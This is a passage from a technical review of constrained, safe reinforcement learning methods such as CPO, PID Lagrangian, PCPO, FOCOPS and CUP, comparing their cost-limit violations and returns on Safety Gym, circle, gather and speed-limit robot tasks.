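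The amount of data per update may also matter. With the simplest robot, CPO followed the limit almost exactly in 2017, but in Safety Gym its average violation with Point was 0.353. Point does not have to learn to walk, so difficult locomotion cannot explain the larger violation. CPO had about 3,300 short episodes per update in Point-Gather, but 30 long ones in Safety Gym. If the cost of single episodes has a standard deviation of 50, an average over 30 episodes will typically be off by about nine, more than a third of the limit. Over the 200 episodes of an Ant-Circle batch, the typical error would be about 3.5. CPO calculates its multiplier from scratch for each batch, whereas λ accumulates over many batches, which lets some of the noise cancel. Noise alone would not obviously raise cost, but it could make CPO's other errors worse.

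Another possible explanation is the weight that CPO gives to distant consequences when it estimates cost advantages. Achiam and colleagues had to lower this setting from 1 to 0.5 for the ant and the humanoid (0.92 worked nearly as well) to stop CPO from exaggerating the cost gradient. An exaggerated gradient would cause the kind of undercorrection in the example above. Ray and colleagues' paper does not list the value they used, though OpenAI released the code for the experiments.

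Tuning could have favoured either side in both papers. A better learning rate might have helped the Lagrangian method in 2017. Better settings might also have helped CPO in 2019, since Ray and colleagues describe no systematic tuning of any algorithm. But the 2019 result does not depend on one implementation of the Lagrangian approach, since PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian both roughly stayed within the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian is also close in design to the Lagrangian method that lost to CPO in 2017.

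The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Each algorithm was run with only three seeds per environment, and the tables have no error bars, but each overall score averages 54 runs. Ray and colleagues also report averages by robot, by difficulty and for a smaller set of six environments. Across these groups, CPO's lowest violation is 0.353, while the highest for a Lagrangian method is 0.056.

There is therefore strong evidence that CPO, as Ray and colleagues ran it, did not enforce the limit, but weaker evidence about the cause. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports a Safety Gym run of CPO with the predictor restored or with much larger batches, which would help to separate the explanations. They also report no runs with CPO's limit set below 25, a simple way to compensate for a steady overshoot.

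### What safety cost in return

The Lagrangian methods gave up most of PPO's return to stay near the limit, and how much they gave up depended heavily on the robot and the amount of clutter.

| Environments | PPO-Lagrangian return | TRPO-Lagrangian return | CPO return | CPO violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.354 | 0.509 | 0.946 | 0.757 |
| Level 2 | 0.126 | 0.153 | 0.621 | 0.428 |
| Point | 0.348 | 0.565 | 1.005 | 0.353 |
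| Car | 0.373 | 0.374 | 0.794 | 0.361 |
| Doggo | 0.0 | 0.054 | 0.552 | 1.065 |

TRPO-Lagrangian had about half of PPO's return on level 1 and 15% on level 2. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, since a safe agent has to go around hazards or wait for a gap. The scores do not include the highest return a safe policy could achieve, so readers cannot tell from them how much of the loss comes from the constraint and how much from weak algorithms.

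By contrast, CPO's violation score falls from 0.757 on level 1 to 0.428 on level 2. The score is divided by PPO's excess cost, and PPO's cost is much higher on level 2, so the lower score does not mean that CPO was safer among more hazards.

Comparing TRPO-Lagrangian with PPO also understates how much return it loses to the constraint. With Point, unconstrained TRPO had a normalised return of 1.436, while TRPO-Lagrangian had 0.565, or 39% as much. The figure was 32% for Car and 8% for Doggo. TRPO's strength with Point also accounts for most of TRPO-Lagrangian's overall lead over PPO-Lagrangian, since the two had almost identical returns with Car.

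Ray and colleagues are fairly optimistic about the Point robot. In several of its environments, Lagrangian methods found policies that met the limit and still earned a worthwhile return, which suggests that constrained algorithms can make progress when the robot is easy to control.

Their recommended test for researchers with little computing power uses six of the suite's 18 environments. Four of the six use Point, and only one is on level 2. TRPO-Lagrangian's average return was 0.565 on these six, compared with 0.331 on all 18. A later paper that reports only the six may therefore make safe behaviour look easier to learn than it was across the suite.

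### Agents that are safe because they do little

With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian roughly met the cost limit, with a normalised violation of 0.021, but its normalised return was 0.0, so on average it earned no reward. TRPO-Lagrangian's return was hardly better, at 0.054. CPO did earn reward, but its violation of 1.065 was slightly higher than that of PPO, which had no information about cost.

The Lagrangian methods struggled when they had to learn to walk with Doggo and avoid hazards at the same time. They learned to avoid hazards when they controlled Point or Car, and PPO and TRPO learned to walk with Doggo and earned high returns. One plausible reason is that a four-legged robot must try many movements before it can walk, and some of these take it into hazards. If λ rises before the agent has learned to earn much reward, the easiest way to reduce cost is to move less, which gives the agent fewer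 chances to learn to walk. Ray and colleagues do not test this explanation.

A robot with a return of zero did not necessarily stand still, either. The agent earns reward for approaching its target and loses it for moving away, so aimless wandering can average out to zero. During training, PPO-Lagrangian's Doggo agents had 22% as many unsafe steps as PPO's, so they evidently moved at least some of the time.

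The student project on Carleton College's *video rendering* page has a clearer case of an agent that stopped moving. The students trained a Car agent with PPO-Lagrangian and set its safety budget "far too low". The trained agent barely moved, and longer training did not help much. This is a single anecdote, but it shows a tight limit can have this effect even on a robot that does not need to learn to walk. In later experiments with Doggo, Achiam used cost limits of 50 and 200 instead of 25.

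Whether such an agent counts as a success depends on which part of the 2019 paper a reader applies. Under its ranking rule, every agent that meets the limit is better than every agent that breaks it, however little the safe agent does. Consider three agents:

| Agent | Return | Final cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stands still, away from all hazards | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B does the task carefully | 15 | 20 | 0.02 |
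| C does the task a little less carefully | 20 | 30 | 0.03 |

Agent C ranks last because its cost is five over the limit. Agents A and B can't be ranked against each other because B has the higher return and A has the lower cost rate. No agent that ever incurs a cost can dominate A, even if it does the task perfectly. For the same reason, PPO-Lagrangian's useless Doggo agents rank above CPO's, which could walk to a target.

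The rule does not rank the two Lagrangian methods on the averages for all 18 environments, because TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian the lower cost rate. On the smaller set of six environments, TRPO-Lagrangian dominates, but only because its cost rate was 0.322 and PPO-Lagrangian's was 0.323, a difference that is meaningless with three seeds.

Ray and colleagues set a higher standard for future algorithms: success means improving return and cost rate at the same time and still ending with a policy that meets the limit. An agent that stands still fails this test because it does not improve return. This standard is more useful than the ranking rule for judging whether an algorithm can do a task safely. Neither Lagrangian method met it with Doggo, even though both had violation scores close to zero. Ray and colleagues also describe safe walking as an unsolved problem,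 and they expected that agents with a memory or a learned model of their environment might do better.

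## 2020: damping the multiplier with PID control

The Lagrangian methods in the 2019 comparison finished close to the cost limit, but final scores don't show how often an agent crossed the limit during training. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) examined cost throughout training. With the basic multiplier update, cost overshot the limit or swung around it in most Safety Gym environments. They traced the swings to the update rule and replaced it with PID control, a method from control engineering.

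### Why λ peaks too late

The basic update keeps a running total of the gaps between cost and limit, so λ rises until cost is back at the limit, and cost then falls well below it.

A loop with two variables, cost C and multiplier λ, is enough to produce this. Suppose that learning to earn reward adds 20 to the average episode cost at every update, and that each unit of λ takes off 10. Cost holds steady when λ = 2. With a limit of 25 and a learning rate of 0.1, each round consists of two steps:

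λ ← λ + 0.1(C − 25)

C ← C + 20 − 10λ

Both runs in the table start at a cost of 45, with λ at 0 before the first update. In the right-hand columns, λ is the same kind of running total plus a proportional term, 0.05(C − 25), which depends only on the current cost.

| Update | Cost, running total only | λ | Cost, with proportional term | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 2 | 45 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 45 | 4 | 35 | 3.50 |
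| 3 | 25 | 4 | 20 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 17.5 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 23.8 | 1.56 |
| 6 | 25 | 0 | 28.1 | 2.09 |
| 7 | 45 | 2 | 27.2 | 2.27 |
| 8 | 45 | 4 | 24.5 | 2.09 |

With the running total alone, cost is back at the limit by update 3, but λ is still at 4, twice the value that would hold cost steady. Cost drops to 5, λ falls to 0, and by update 7 the loop is back where it started, so the cycle repeats forever. With the proportional term, λ peaks while cost is still above the limit and is already falling by the time cost drops below it. The swings shrink by about 30% per update.

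In control engineering, integral control is a rule that responds to a running total of past errors. Stooke and colleagues recognised this kind of control in a training run on DoggoButton1 (the four-legged robot on the easier Button level). In that run, λ trailed cost by a quarter of a cycle, a typical symptom of a badly tuned integral controller.

They also give a more general explanation, based on an analysis that Platt and Barr published in 1988. Let x be the policy's parameters, f the quantity to minimise (here, reward with its sign reversed), g the amount by which cost exceeds the limit, and α the learning rate of λ. If training runs in continuous time with exact gradients, the parameters obey

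ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This has the form of the equation for a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the parameters back towards the limit, and the middle term acts as friction, which comes from the curvature of the reward and the cost. The toy loop never settles because it has no curvature and therefore no friction. A proportional term of strength β adds β∇g∇gᵀ to A, which can increase the friction but never reduce it.

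This explains why the change should help, but it doesn't guarantee that a real training run will settle. Platt and Barr's proof of convergence requires A to be positive definite, meaning friction in every direction, and the curvature of a neural-network policy may not provide that. Updates also come in discrete steps, so a large proportional coefficient can overcorrect. In the toy loop, a coefficient above 0.15 makes the swings grow. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) notes that the control view also assumes that raising the multiplier lowers the constrained quantity. A policy update based on a poor estimate of the cost gradient could violate that assumption.

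### The PID update

PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. After each batch, Stooke and colleagues calculate:

Δ = J_C − d

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

∂ = max(0, J_C − previous J_C)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

The user chooses the three coefficients, or gains. Setting K_P and K_D to zero reduces the method to the basic update, with K_I as its learning rate.

The proportional term, K_P Δ, responds to the current violation. It raises λ as soon as cost exceeds the limit and lowers λ as soon as cost falls below it.

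The integral term, K_I I, responds to accumulated violation. It causes the lag, but the method needs it because Δ is zero when cost is exactly at the limit, and the integral term then keeps λ high enough to offset the incentive to earn more reward. With only its proportional term, the toy loop would settle at a cost of 65, because λ would reach the required 2 only when cost was 40 above the limit.

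The derivative term, K_D ∂, responds to rising cost, even when cost is still under the limit. Suppose cost rises from 10 to 20 with a limit of 25, I is zero, K_P is 0.05 and K_D is 0.1. Then λ = 0.05 × (−5) + 0.1 × 10 = 0.75, so the agent is penalized for cost before it exceeds the limit. The term is zero when cost falls, so it never slows the decrease.

Measured costs are noisy, and their derivative is even noisier. Stooke and colleagues therefore smoothed the proportional and derivative inputs with moving averages and measured the rise in cost over 15 updates instead of one.

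The proportional part is less new than the 2020 paper suggests. The paper describes the rule as similar in effect to the quadratic penalty method, a technique from 1969 that adds a penalty on the squared violation. In his thesis a year later, Achiam shows that combining the penalty method with the standard multiplier update gives exactly the proportional-integral rule. The control view does add the derivative term.

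### Rescaling the objective

If the multiplier jumps from one batch to the next, the policy update can become too large. The agent maximises J_R − λJ_C, so at λ = 9 the cost gradient is multiplied by nine, and the resulting step may destabilise learning. Stooke and colleagues divide the whole objective by 1 + λ, as OmniSafe does in its PPO-Lagrangian code. For any fixed λ, this division changes only the size of the steps and leaves the best policy unchanged.

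They also predict future reward and future cost separately, although both predictors share parameters with the policy network. Some earlier methods predicted the two as a single sum, with cost weighted by λ, and that prediction would be out of date whenever λ changed quickly.

Another adjustment accounts for the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, but λ and all three gains must also be ten times larger to produce the same training run. Stooke and colleagues therefore multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length, so that λ = 1 always gives the two gradients equal influence. On PointGoal1, with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10, the training curves were nearly identical with this adjustment and very different without it. The main experiments did not use it.

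### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues built the method on PPO and compared it with the basic update under the same rescaling. They studied four environments in detail:

| Environment | Cost limit | Share of steps that may be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 2.5% |
| CarButton1 | 50 | 5% |
| DoggoGoal2 | 50 | 5% |
| DoggoButton1 | 200 (also 50, 100 and 150) | 20% (also 5%, 10% and 15%) |

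The experiments in each environment varied K_I over several orders of magnitude, with K_P at 0, 0.25 or 1, and averaged four runs per setting. Unconstrained PPO exceeded every limit by a wide margin.

To measure safety during training, they added up the violations over all updates:

total violation = Σₖ max(0, C(πₖ) − d)

Here C(πₖ) is the average undiscounted episode cost at update k. In this sum, unlike in the cost rate, an overcautious period doesn't make up for a dangerous one. In the toy loop, the endless cycle has an average cost of exactly 25, so its cost rate is on target, yet it adds 40 to the total violation every six updates. The damped loop adds about 33 in its first six updates and about 3 in the next six. But the sum grows with the number of updates, so it can't be compared between papers with different training lengths.

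The proportional term reduced total violation in all four environments for every K_I below about 0.1. At higher values, the integral term changed so fast that it dominated. On DoggoButton1, the basic update made both cost and return oscillate, and a K_P of 1 damped the oscillations at all four cost limits.

Raising K_I in the basic method can also reduce the swings, but this lowers return. On DoggoButton1 with a cost limit of 200, a K_I of 0.1 removed the cost oscillations but made λ jump between extremes from one update to the next. The agent learned almost only about reward in some updates and almost only about cost in others, and its final return was lower. With a K_I of 0.001 and a proportional term, λ stayed fairly steady and return stayed high.

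The strongest evidence for the new rule comes from DoggoGoal2. When Stooke and colleagues plotted final return against total violation, the proportional-integral agents reached combinations of high return and low violation that the basic update did not reach at any K_I they tried. This comparison is stronger than the 2017 one between CPO and a Lagrangian method, which covered only two learning rates for the multiplier. Each setting had only four runs, but the advantage appeared across a wide range of gains and with all three robots, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

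There is less evidence for the derivative term, which the main sweeps left out. On DoggoButton1, it removed the overshoot that remained with integral and proportional-integral control. Stooke and colleagues also raised the cost limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. With the derivative term, cost overshot the new limit less and climbed towards it more gradually, which would have given someone monitoring a real system more time to step in.

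### Robust to one gain, untested against CPO

The 2020 paper claims a new state of the art in Safety Gym but reports no runs of CPO. It relies on the 2019 benchmarks, in which CPO was worse than Lagrangian methods at enforcing the limit. An improved Lagrangian method would probably beat CPO on the same tasks, but this is an inference from two separate sets of experiments.

The two sets also differ in ways that could affect the scores. Stooke and colleagues gave their agents a recurrent network, which lets a policy use what it observed earlier in the episode, and hidden layers of 512 units instead of 256. Of the four environments, only PointGoal1 kept the 2019 limit of 25. In 2019 the Doggo agents had met that limit but got almost no return, and now their limits were at least twice as high. Their good returns therefore don't show that PID control solved safe walking under the original limit.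 The comparison between PID and the basic update avoids these problems, since both used the same network and limits.

The new rule lets a user choose K_I less carefully, but the user must also set K_P, and K_D if the derivative term is used. Stooke and colleagues tuned the gains by hand and present this as a sign that tuning is easy. They did not test one fixed set of gains on environments they had not used for tuning, and their four detailed studies include none of the Push tasks.

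Achiam notes that the basic method's oscillations rule it out when crossing the limit even once would be catastrophic. PID control damps these oscillations, but the cost can still overshoot the limit. PID control has no bound on violations, and its proportional and integral terms raise λ only after the measured cost has exceeded the limit.

### Later tests and variants

An independent comparison in *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a different safety method, found no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. On the Car Goal task, both had an average task score of 2.91. PID had a slightly lower average cost, 13.72 against 16.65, but the worst 1% of its episodes had costs above 83, against about 64 for TRPO-Lagrangian. An agent with no constraint had an average cost of only 19.88, so the task left little room for either method to show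 an advantage. These averages also don't measure whether cost oscillated from one update to the next, which is the problem PID was meant to fix.

*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) points out that the integral term's running total grows very quickly when the limit is tight and the first policies are unsafe. If cost is 100 above the limit for ten updates, the total reaches 1,000, and it takes 100 updates at ten below the limit to clear it. The paper replaces the total with a weighted average of past violations, which in this example could never exceed 100. But the formula implies that once cost settles at the limit, the average decays to zero and no longer holds λ up, so a small steady violation can return. *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026) also changes how the multiplier's stored value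 is updated. It first calculates the multiplier that would apply after the floor at zero, then updates the stored value using the difference between the two.

In *Predictive Lagrangian Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) treat PID as one of many possible controllers. Their method predicts how the next 20 policy updates would respond to different multipliers, chooses the sequence with the smallest predicted violations, applies the first value and plans again. They tested it on two control problems, a double integrator (a point that the agent pushes along a line) and a pole balanced on a cart. On the double integrator, the set of starting states from which the trained policy stayed safe was up to 7.2% larger than with PID, for similar reward. But they compared it with a single set of PID gains, and both problems have simple, known equations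 of motion. The result does not show that prediction would help in Safety Gym, where the algorithm would have to forecast the effect of each update from noisy episodes.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) ran the closest later test of PID on Safety-Gymnasium in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They found that neither PID nor the basic update was consistently better across two cost limits per task.

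## 2020 to 2022: projection and first-order methods

While PID control improved the multiplier in Lagrangian methods, other researchers worked on CPO. They tried to keep its main advantage, that every update takes the cost limit into account, while fixing how it computes the update. That computation has three weaknesses: it approximates the estimates of reward, cost and policy change with a Taylor expansion, it needs the inverse of a very large matrix, and it has no solution when the agent is too far over the limit. Three algorithms published between 2020 and 2022, PCPO, FOCOPS and CUP, each removed at least one of these weaknesses. Most of the evidence for them comes from circle, gather and speed-limit tasks, not Safety Gym.

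### PCPO: a reward step, then a projection

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO; Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits each policy update into two steps. PCPO first takes the step TRPO would take, ignoring cost. If the resulting policy's estimated cost is over the limit, PCPO then moves to the nearest policy whose estimated cost is within the limit.

In the notation used for CPO, where g and b are the gradients of reward and cost and c is the current excess over the limit, the two steps are:

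x½ = √(2δ / (gᵀH⁻¹g)) · H⁻¹g

x = x½ − max(0, (bᵀx½ + c) / (bᵀL⁻¹b)) · L⁻¹b

The term bᵀx½ + c is the predicted excess after the reward step. If it is negative, the second step does nothing. The matrix L determines what "nearest" means. With L = I (the identity matrix), PCPO minimises the ordinary (L²) distance between parameters. With L = H, it minimises an approximation of the KL divergence, which measures the change in the agent's action probabilities.

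The two-parameter example used for CPO shows the difference between the algorithms. The limit is 25, g = (1, 1), b = (100, 0), H is the identity, and a step inside the trust region is at most 0.1 long. Both versions of PCPO take the same step here because L is the same in both when H is the identity.

| Current cost | PCPO's change x | Predicted cost, PCPO | Predicted cost, CPO | Change in reward, PCPO | Change in reward, CPO |
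|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.071, 0.071) | 17.1 | 17.1 | +0.141 | +0.141 |
| 24 | (0.010, 0.071) | 25 | 25 | +0.081 | +0.109 |
| 30 | (−0.050, 0.071) | 25 | 25 | +0.021 | +0.037 |
| 40 | (−0.150, 0.071) | 25 | 30 | −0.079 | −0.100 |

At a cost of 40, CPO has to abandon reward and take a recovery step. PCPO still has a solution, but its step has a length of 0.166, well outside the trust region. The straight-line estimate of cost is reliable only for small steps, so the predicted cost of 25 is least reliable in the case PCPO was meant to fix. At costs of 24 and 30, PCPO gains less reward than CPO because it doesn't use the room in the trust region that the projection frees up.

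The two distance measures lead to different projections when the parameters interact. Suppose H has 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, so that raising both parameters together changes behaviour more than raising one and lowering the other. From a cost of 24, the reward step is (0.058, 0.058), with a predicted cost of 29.8. The L² projection lowers only the first parameter and ends at (0.010, 0.058). The KL projection also raises the second parameter, which partly offsets the change in behaviour from lowering the first, and ends at (0.010, 0.082). Both meet the limit, but the KL projection changes the policy's behaviour about 25% less and, in this example, gains more reward.

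PCPO removes CPO's infeasible update but keeps its other two weaknesses. It still relies on a Taylor expansion and uses conjugate gradients to approximate products with H⁻¹. It also drops CPO's line search.

Yang and colleagues prove the same bound as CPO's on the next policy's cost when the current policy meets the limit. They also prove a bound for policies that start over the limit, which CPO's proof doesn't cover. This second bound replaces δ with δ + c²/(2bᵀH⁻¹b), so it loosens as the violation grows. Neither bound is tight enough to be useful in practice. Their circle and gather experiments used δ = 10⁻⁴ and the same discount factor as in 2017, so with ε = 1 the permitted excess is about 560, still well above the maximum possible cost of 200.

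### PCPO on circle, gather and traffic tasks

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on Circle and Gather from the 2017 paper, each with the point robot and the ant, and on two traffic simulations. In Grid, the agent controls traffic lights and must not keep a light red for more than seven seconds in a row. In Bottleneck, it steers autonomous cars through a merge and must not hold up human drivers for more than ten seconds. They ran each algorithm five times per task. CPO was the main baseline, and TRPO was an unconstrained reference. They compared PCPO with a Lagrangian method and a fixed penalty only on the two tasks with the point robot.

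"Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization" (PCPO) reports about 3.5 times less constraint violation and around 15% more reward across the tasks than the best earlier methods. For the same gain in reward, PCPO had 66 times less violation than CPO on Point-Circle and 15 times less on Point-Gather. Ratios like these can become very large when the better algorithm has almost no violations, so they don't show how far over the limit CPO went.

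The settings may also have hurt CPO. In 2017, CPO had roughly kept to the limit on the same circle and gather tasks with δ = 0.01. Yang and colleagues used a δ 100 times smaller for every algorithm. The length of CPO's recovery step is proportional to √δ, so CPO needed about ten times as many updates to undo a given violation, while δ does not limit the length of PCPO's projection. Yang and colleagues also left out the predictor of unsafe states that had given CPO a safety margin in 2017.

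Yang and colleagues also ran a test with only 1% of the usual data per update. Reward and cost fluctuated more, but PCPO still did better than CPO on both. This is relevant to the Safety Gym results, where CPO had only 30 or 60 episodes per update.

The choice of distance also mattered. The L² version had fewer violations than the KL version except with the point robot, but its reward was less steady. The guarantees cover the KL version, yet on Grid it had more violations than TRPO, which ignores the constraint. Yang and colleagues traced this to the matrix inversion. Ten iterations of conjugate gradients gave a poor estimate of the direction that lowers cost, and increasing them to 20 improved the estimate and reduced violations.

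### FOCOPS: find the best policy first, then fit the network

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, argued that PCPO did not consistently beat CPO in its own experiments. Their algorithm, FOCOPS, avoids both the Taylor expansion and the matrix. It starts from the problem that CPO tries to solve at each update but first ignores the neural network, and asks which policy would be best if the agent could choose any action probabilities in any state. That problem has an explicit answer:

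π*(a|s) = π_k(a|s) · exp[(A_R(s, a) − νA_C(s, a)) / τ] / Z(s)

Here ν is the weight on cost, as in CPO, and Z(s) makes the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The temperature τ sets how far the new policy moves from the old one.

Suppose an agent in some state is equally likely to cut through a hazard or go around it. The shortcut has an advantage of +1 for both reward and cost, and the detour has −1 for both. With τ = 1.5, the value used in the speed-limit experiments, the best policy takes the shortcut 79% of the time if ν = 0, 50% if ν = 1 and 21% if ν = 2.

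The network usually can't reproduce π* exactly, so FOCOPS trains it to come as close as possible in KL divergence, averaged over the states that the current policy visits. Zhang and colleagues call this a projection too, but PCPO projects onto the policies that meet the cost limit, while FOCOPS projects onto the policies that the network can represent. The fit needs only ordinary gradient descent. FOCOPS ignores states in which the new policy has already moved too far from the old one and stops the update early if the average change exceeds δ.

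The exact values of τ and ν are too expensive to compute, since Z(s) requires a sum or integral over all actions in every state. Zhang and colleagues therefore fix τ in advance and update ν with a rule of thumb:

ν ← ν + α(J_C − d), kept between 0 and ν_max

Apart from the upper cap, this is how a Lagrangian method updates its multiplier, so in FOCOPS, unlike in CPO, violations in earlier batches affect later updates. The FOCOPS formula also assumes that the current policy meets the limit. When it doesn't, FOCOPS relies on ν rising until cost falls. CPO's bound applies to the ideal policy π*, not to the network fitted to it with an approximate ν. In practice, FOCOPS is therefore close to a Lagrangian method with a different policy update, and its results are weak evidence about whether CPO's control of each step helps.

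### FOCOPS on speed-limit and circle tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared FOCOPS with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian on eight tasks, with ten seeds each. In six of the tasks, a simulated robot learns to move forward under a speed limit. The cost at each step is the robot's speed, and the limit is half of what unconstrained PPO reached after a million steps. Because the limit applies to total speed, a robot can sprint briefly if it is slow the rest of the time. The other two tasks are versions of Circle with an ant and a humanoid. The table gives average reward, then average cost.

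| Task (cost limit) | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (103.12) | 1,291 / 98.8 | 1,586 / 107.8 | 1,406 / 100.3 | 1,830 / 102.8 |
| HalfCheetah (151.99) | 1,141 / 151.5 | 1,622 / 164.9 | 1,471 / 150.1 | 1,612 / 152.4 |
| Hopper (82.75) | 1,434 / 81.3 | 750 / 87.6 | 1,167 / 80.4 | 1,953 / 81.8 |
| Humanoid (20.14) | 471 / 18.9 | 4,062 / 19.2 | 3,953 / 15.8 | 4,530 / 18.6 |
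| Swimmer (24.52) | 29.7 / 24.7 | 21.2 / 28.6 | 20.3 / 23.9 | 31.9 / 25.3 |
| Walker2d (81.89) | 2,074 / 81.7 | 1,153 / 80.8 | 1,040 / 78.1 | 2,486 / 81.3 |
| Ant-Circle (50) | 637 / 50.4 | 417 / 50.4 | 391 / 50.0 | 966 / 49.9 |
| Humanoid-Circle (50) | 1,025 / 50.3 | 698 / 49.6 | 671 / 47.9 | 1,106 / 49.9 |

FOCOPS had the highest reward on seven of the eight tasks. On the eighth, HalfCheetah, TRPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more but exceeded the limit by nearly 9%. FOCOPS also finished slightly over the limit on HalfCheetah and Swimmer.

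CPO finished at or below the cost limit on all eight tasks, while TRPO-Lagrangian was clearly over it on four. The 2019 comparison in Safety Gym had found the reverse, so CPO's failure there was evidently not general. Speed-limit tasks may suit CPO better because they assign a cost at every step and have no obstacles that move between episodes. The implementation may also have made a difference, since Zhang and colleagues wrote their own version of CPO.

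On the speed-limit tasks, Zhang and colleagues then took each algorithm's best agent among those that met the cost limit and tested it on ten new random seeds. FOCOPS still had the highest reward on five of the six tasks. But its average cost was 2% to 7% above the limit on Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, even though they had chosen the agents partly for meeting that limit. FOCOPS was not very sensitive to its settings. Removing the cap on ν reduced performance by 0.3% on average, and other values of τ reduced it by 7.4%.

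### CUP: both steps without a Taylor expansion

CUP, short for Constrained Update Projection, comes from Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (a different Yang from PCPO's). It has the same two stages as PCPO but works with the reward and cost estimates themselves:

1. Find the policy that maximises estimated reward minus α√KL, where KL measures the change from the current policy.
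2. Among the policies for which estimated cost plus β√KL is at most d, find the one closest to the result of the first step.

The term β√KL is a safety margin that grows as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. CUP carries out both steps by gradient descent, so it needs neither the Taylor expansion nor the inverse of H. It also needs no separate recovery step, because an unsafe policy goes through the same projection as any other. In theory, CUP is the only one of the three methods that removes all of CPO's weak points.

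However, the projection requires a multiplier. According to Yang, Ji and colleagues, it changes by η(J_C − d) at each update and never falls below zero. CUP therefore has an accumulating multiplier, as FOCOPS did, and could in principle have the same lag.

The paper's main theoretical contribution is a bound that covers generalised advantage estimation (GAE). This common technique blends short-term predictions with longer stretches of observed reward or cost, using a setting m between 0 and 1. Earlier algorithms used GAE, but CPO's theory did not cover it. With N for the number of states, χ for the KL divergence of the reward step and ε for the largest error in one state, the new bound simplifies to:

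J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + β√(2χ) · ε · γ(1 − m)(1 + γm(N − 1)) / (1 − γ)²

At m = 0, the fraction reduces to the γ/(1 − γ)² in CPO's bound, so the result is more general, but it isn't tighter for robots. With γ = 0.99 and the common choice of m = 0.95, the fraction is smaller than CPO's only if the task has at most 21 states. A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so N is infinite and the bound places no limit on cost. The role of β also looks wrong, because setting β to zero would remove the excess from the bound even though it also removes the safety margin from the projection and should make violations more likely.

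Yang, Ji and colleagues tested CUP on four of the speed-limit tasks and Humanoid-Circle, with ten seeds and essentially the same limits as Zhang, Vuong and Ross. They compared it with PCPO, FOCOPS, CPO and the two Lagrangian methods. CUP met the limit on all five tasks and had the highest return on four. On the fifth, Swimmer, PCPO and PPO-Lagrangian had higher returns but more than twice the permitted cost. PCPO also exceeded the limit on Ant (174.8 against 103) and Humanoid (48.7 against 20).

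These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. The table gives both papers' results for the same algorithms on the same tasks, again with reward first and cost second.

| Task (approximate limit) | Algorithm | Zhang, Vuong and Ross | Yang, Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (103) | CPO | 1,406 / 100 | 1,030 / 121 |
| Swimmer (24.5) | CPO | 20 / 24 | 19 / 42 |
| Hopper (83) | FOCOPS | 1,953 / 82 | 1,688 / 102 |
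| Humanoid (20) | TRPO-Lagrangian | 4,062 / 19 | 308 / 18 |
| Humanoid (20) | FOCOPS | 4,530 / 19 | 543 / 20 |

In the CUP paper, CUP's return on Humanoid was 1,067, about twice that of FOCOPS. In the earlier FOCOPS paper, however, FOCOPS achieved more than four times CUP's return. Different training lengths, code or tuning could explain the gap between the two papers' FOCOPS results, but it is much larger than most of the differences between algorithms. CUP's lead over FOCOPS is therefore weak evidence that CUP is the better method.

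### Penalties and switching

Two other methods use neither a projection nor a running multiplier. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduces P3O, which adds a penalty to PPO's objective. The penalty is zero while the estimated cost is under the limit and grows in proportion to the excess above it. A fixed penalty on every unsafe event has to match the exact trade-off between reward and cost, but P3O's penalty weight, κ, does not. If the correct Lagrange multiplier is 2, then κ = 3 and κ = 30 have the same solution in theory, though in practice a very large κ also magnifies estimation errors. P3O handles unsafe starting policies without a recovery step. *CRPO* (2020) uses no penalty weight. It improves reward while the constraints hold and reduces the cost of a violated constraint when one does not, so an agent near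 the limit may alternate between the two kinds of update.

### How much of this evidence comes from Safety Gym

| Algorithm | Main tasks | Seeds | Use of Safety Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCPO | 2 circle, 2 gather, 2 traffic | 5 | None |
| FOCOPS | 6 speed-limit, 2 circle | 10 | None |
| CUP | 4 speed-limit, 1 circle | 10 | Learning curves from 3 seeds |
| P3O | Circle, gather, navigation, multi-agent | 5 on circle and gather | Navigation has similar hazards and pillars |

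The P3O paper compares its algorithm with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS. Its navigation task sets separate limits for hazards and pillars, so the scores would not be comparable with the 2019 results, which used a single total.

The CUP paper is therefore the only one of the three main papers with results on Safety Gym itself. Yang, Ji and colleagues discuss two of the easier tasks, PointGoal1 and PointButton1, and call the results "relatively complex". They report that CPO and PCPO did not reliably start from policies within the limit, and they attribute this to the Taylor expansion. This is an odd explanation for an agent's first policy, which exists before any update. If they mean policies from early in training, their explanation agrees with Ray and colleagues' view that approximation errors caused CPO's violations in 2019. But none of the CUP paper's runs changes only the approximation,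 and its table of final scores omits Safety Gym.

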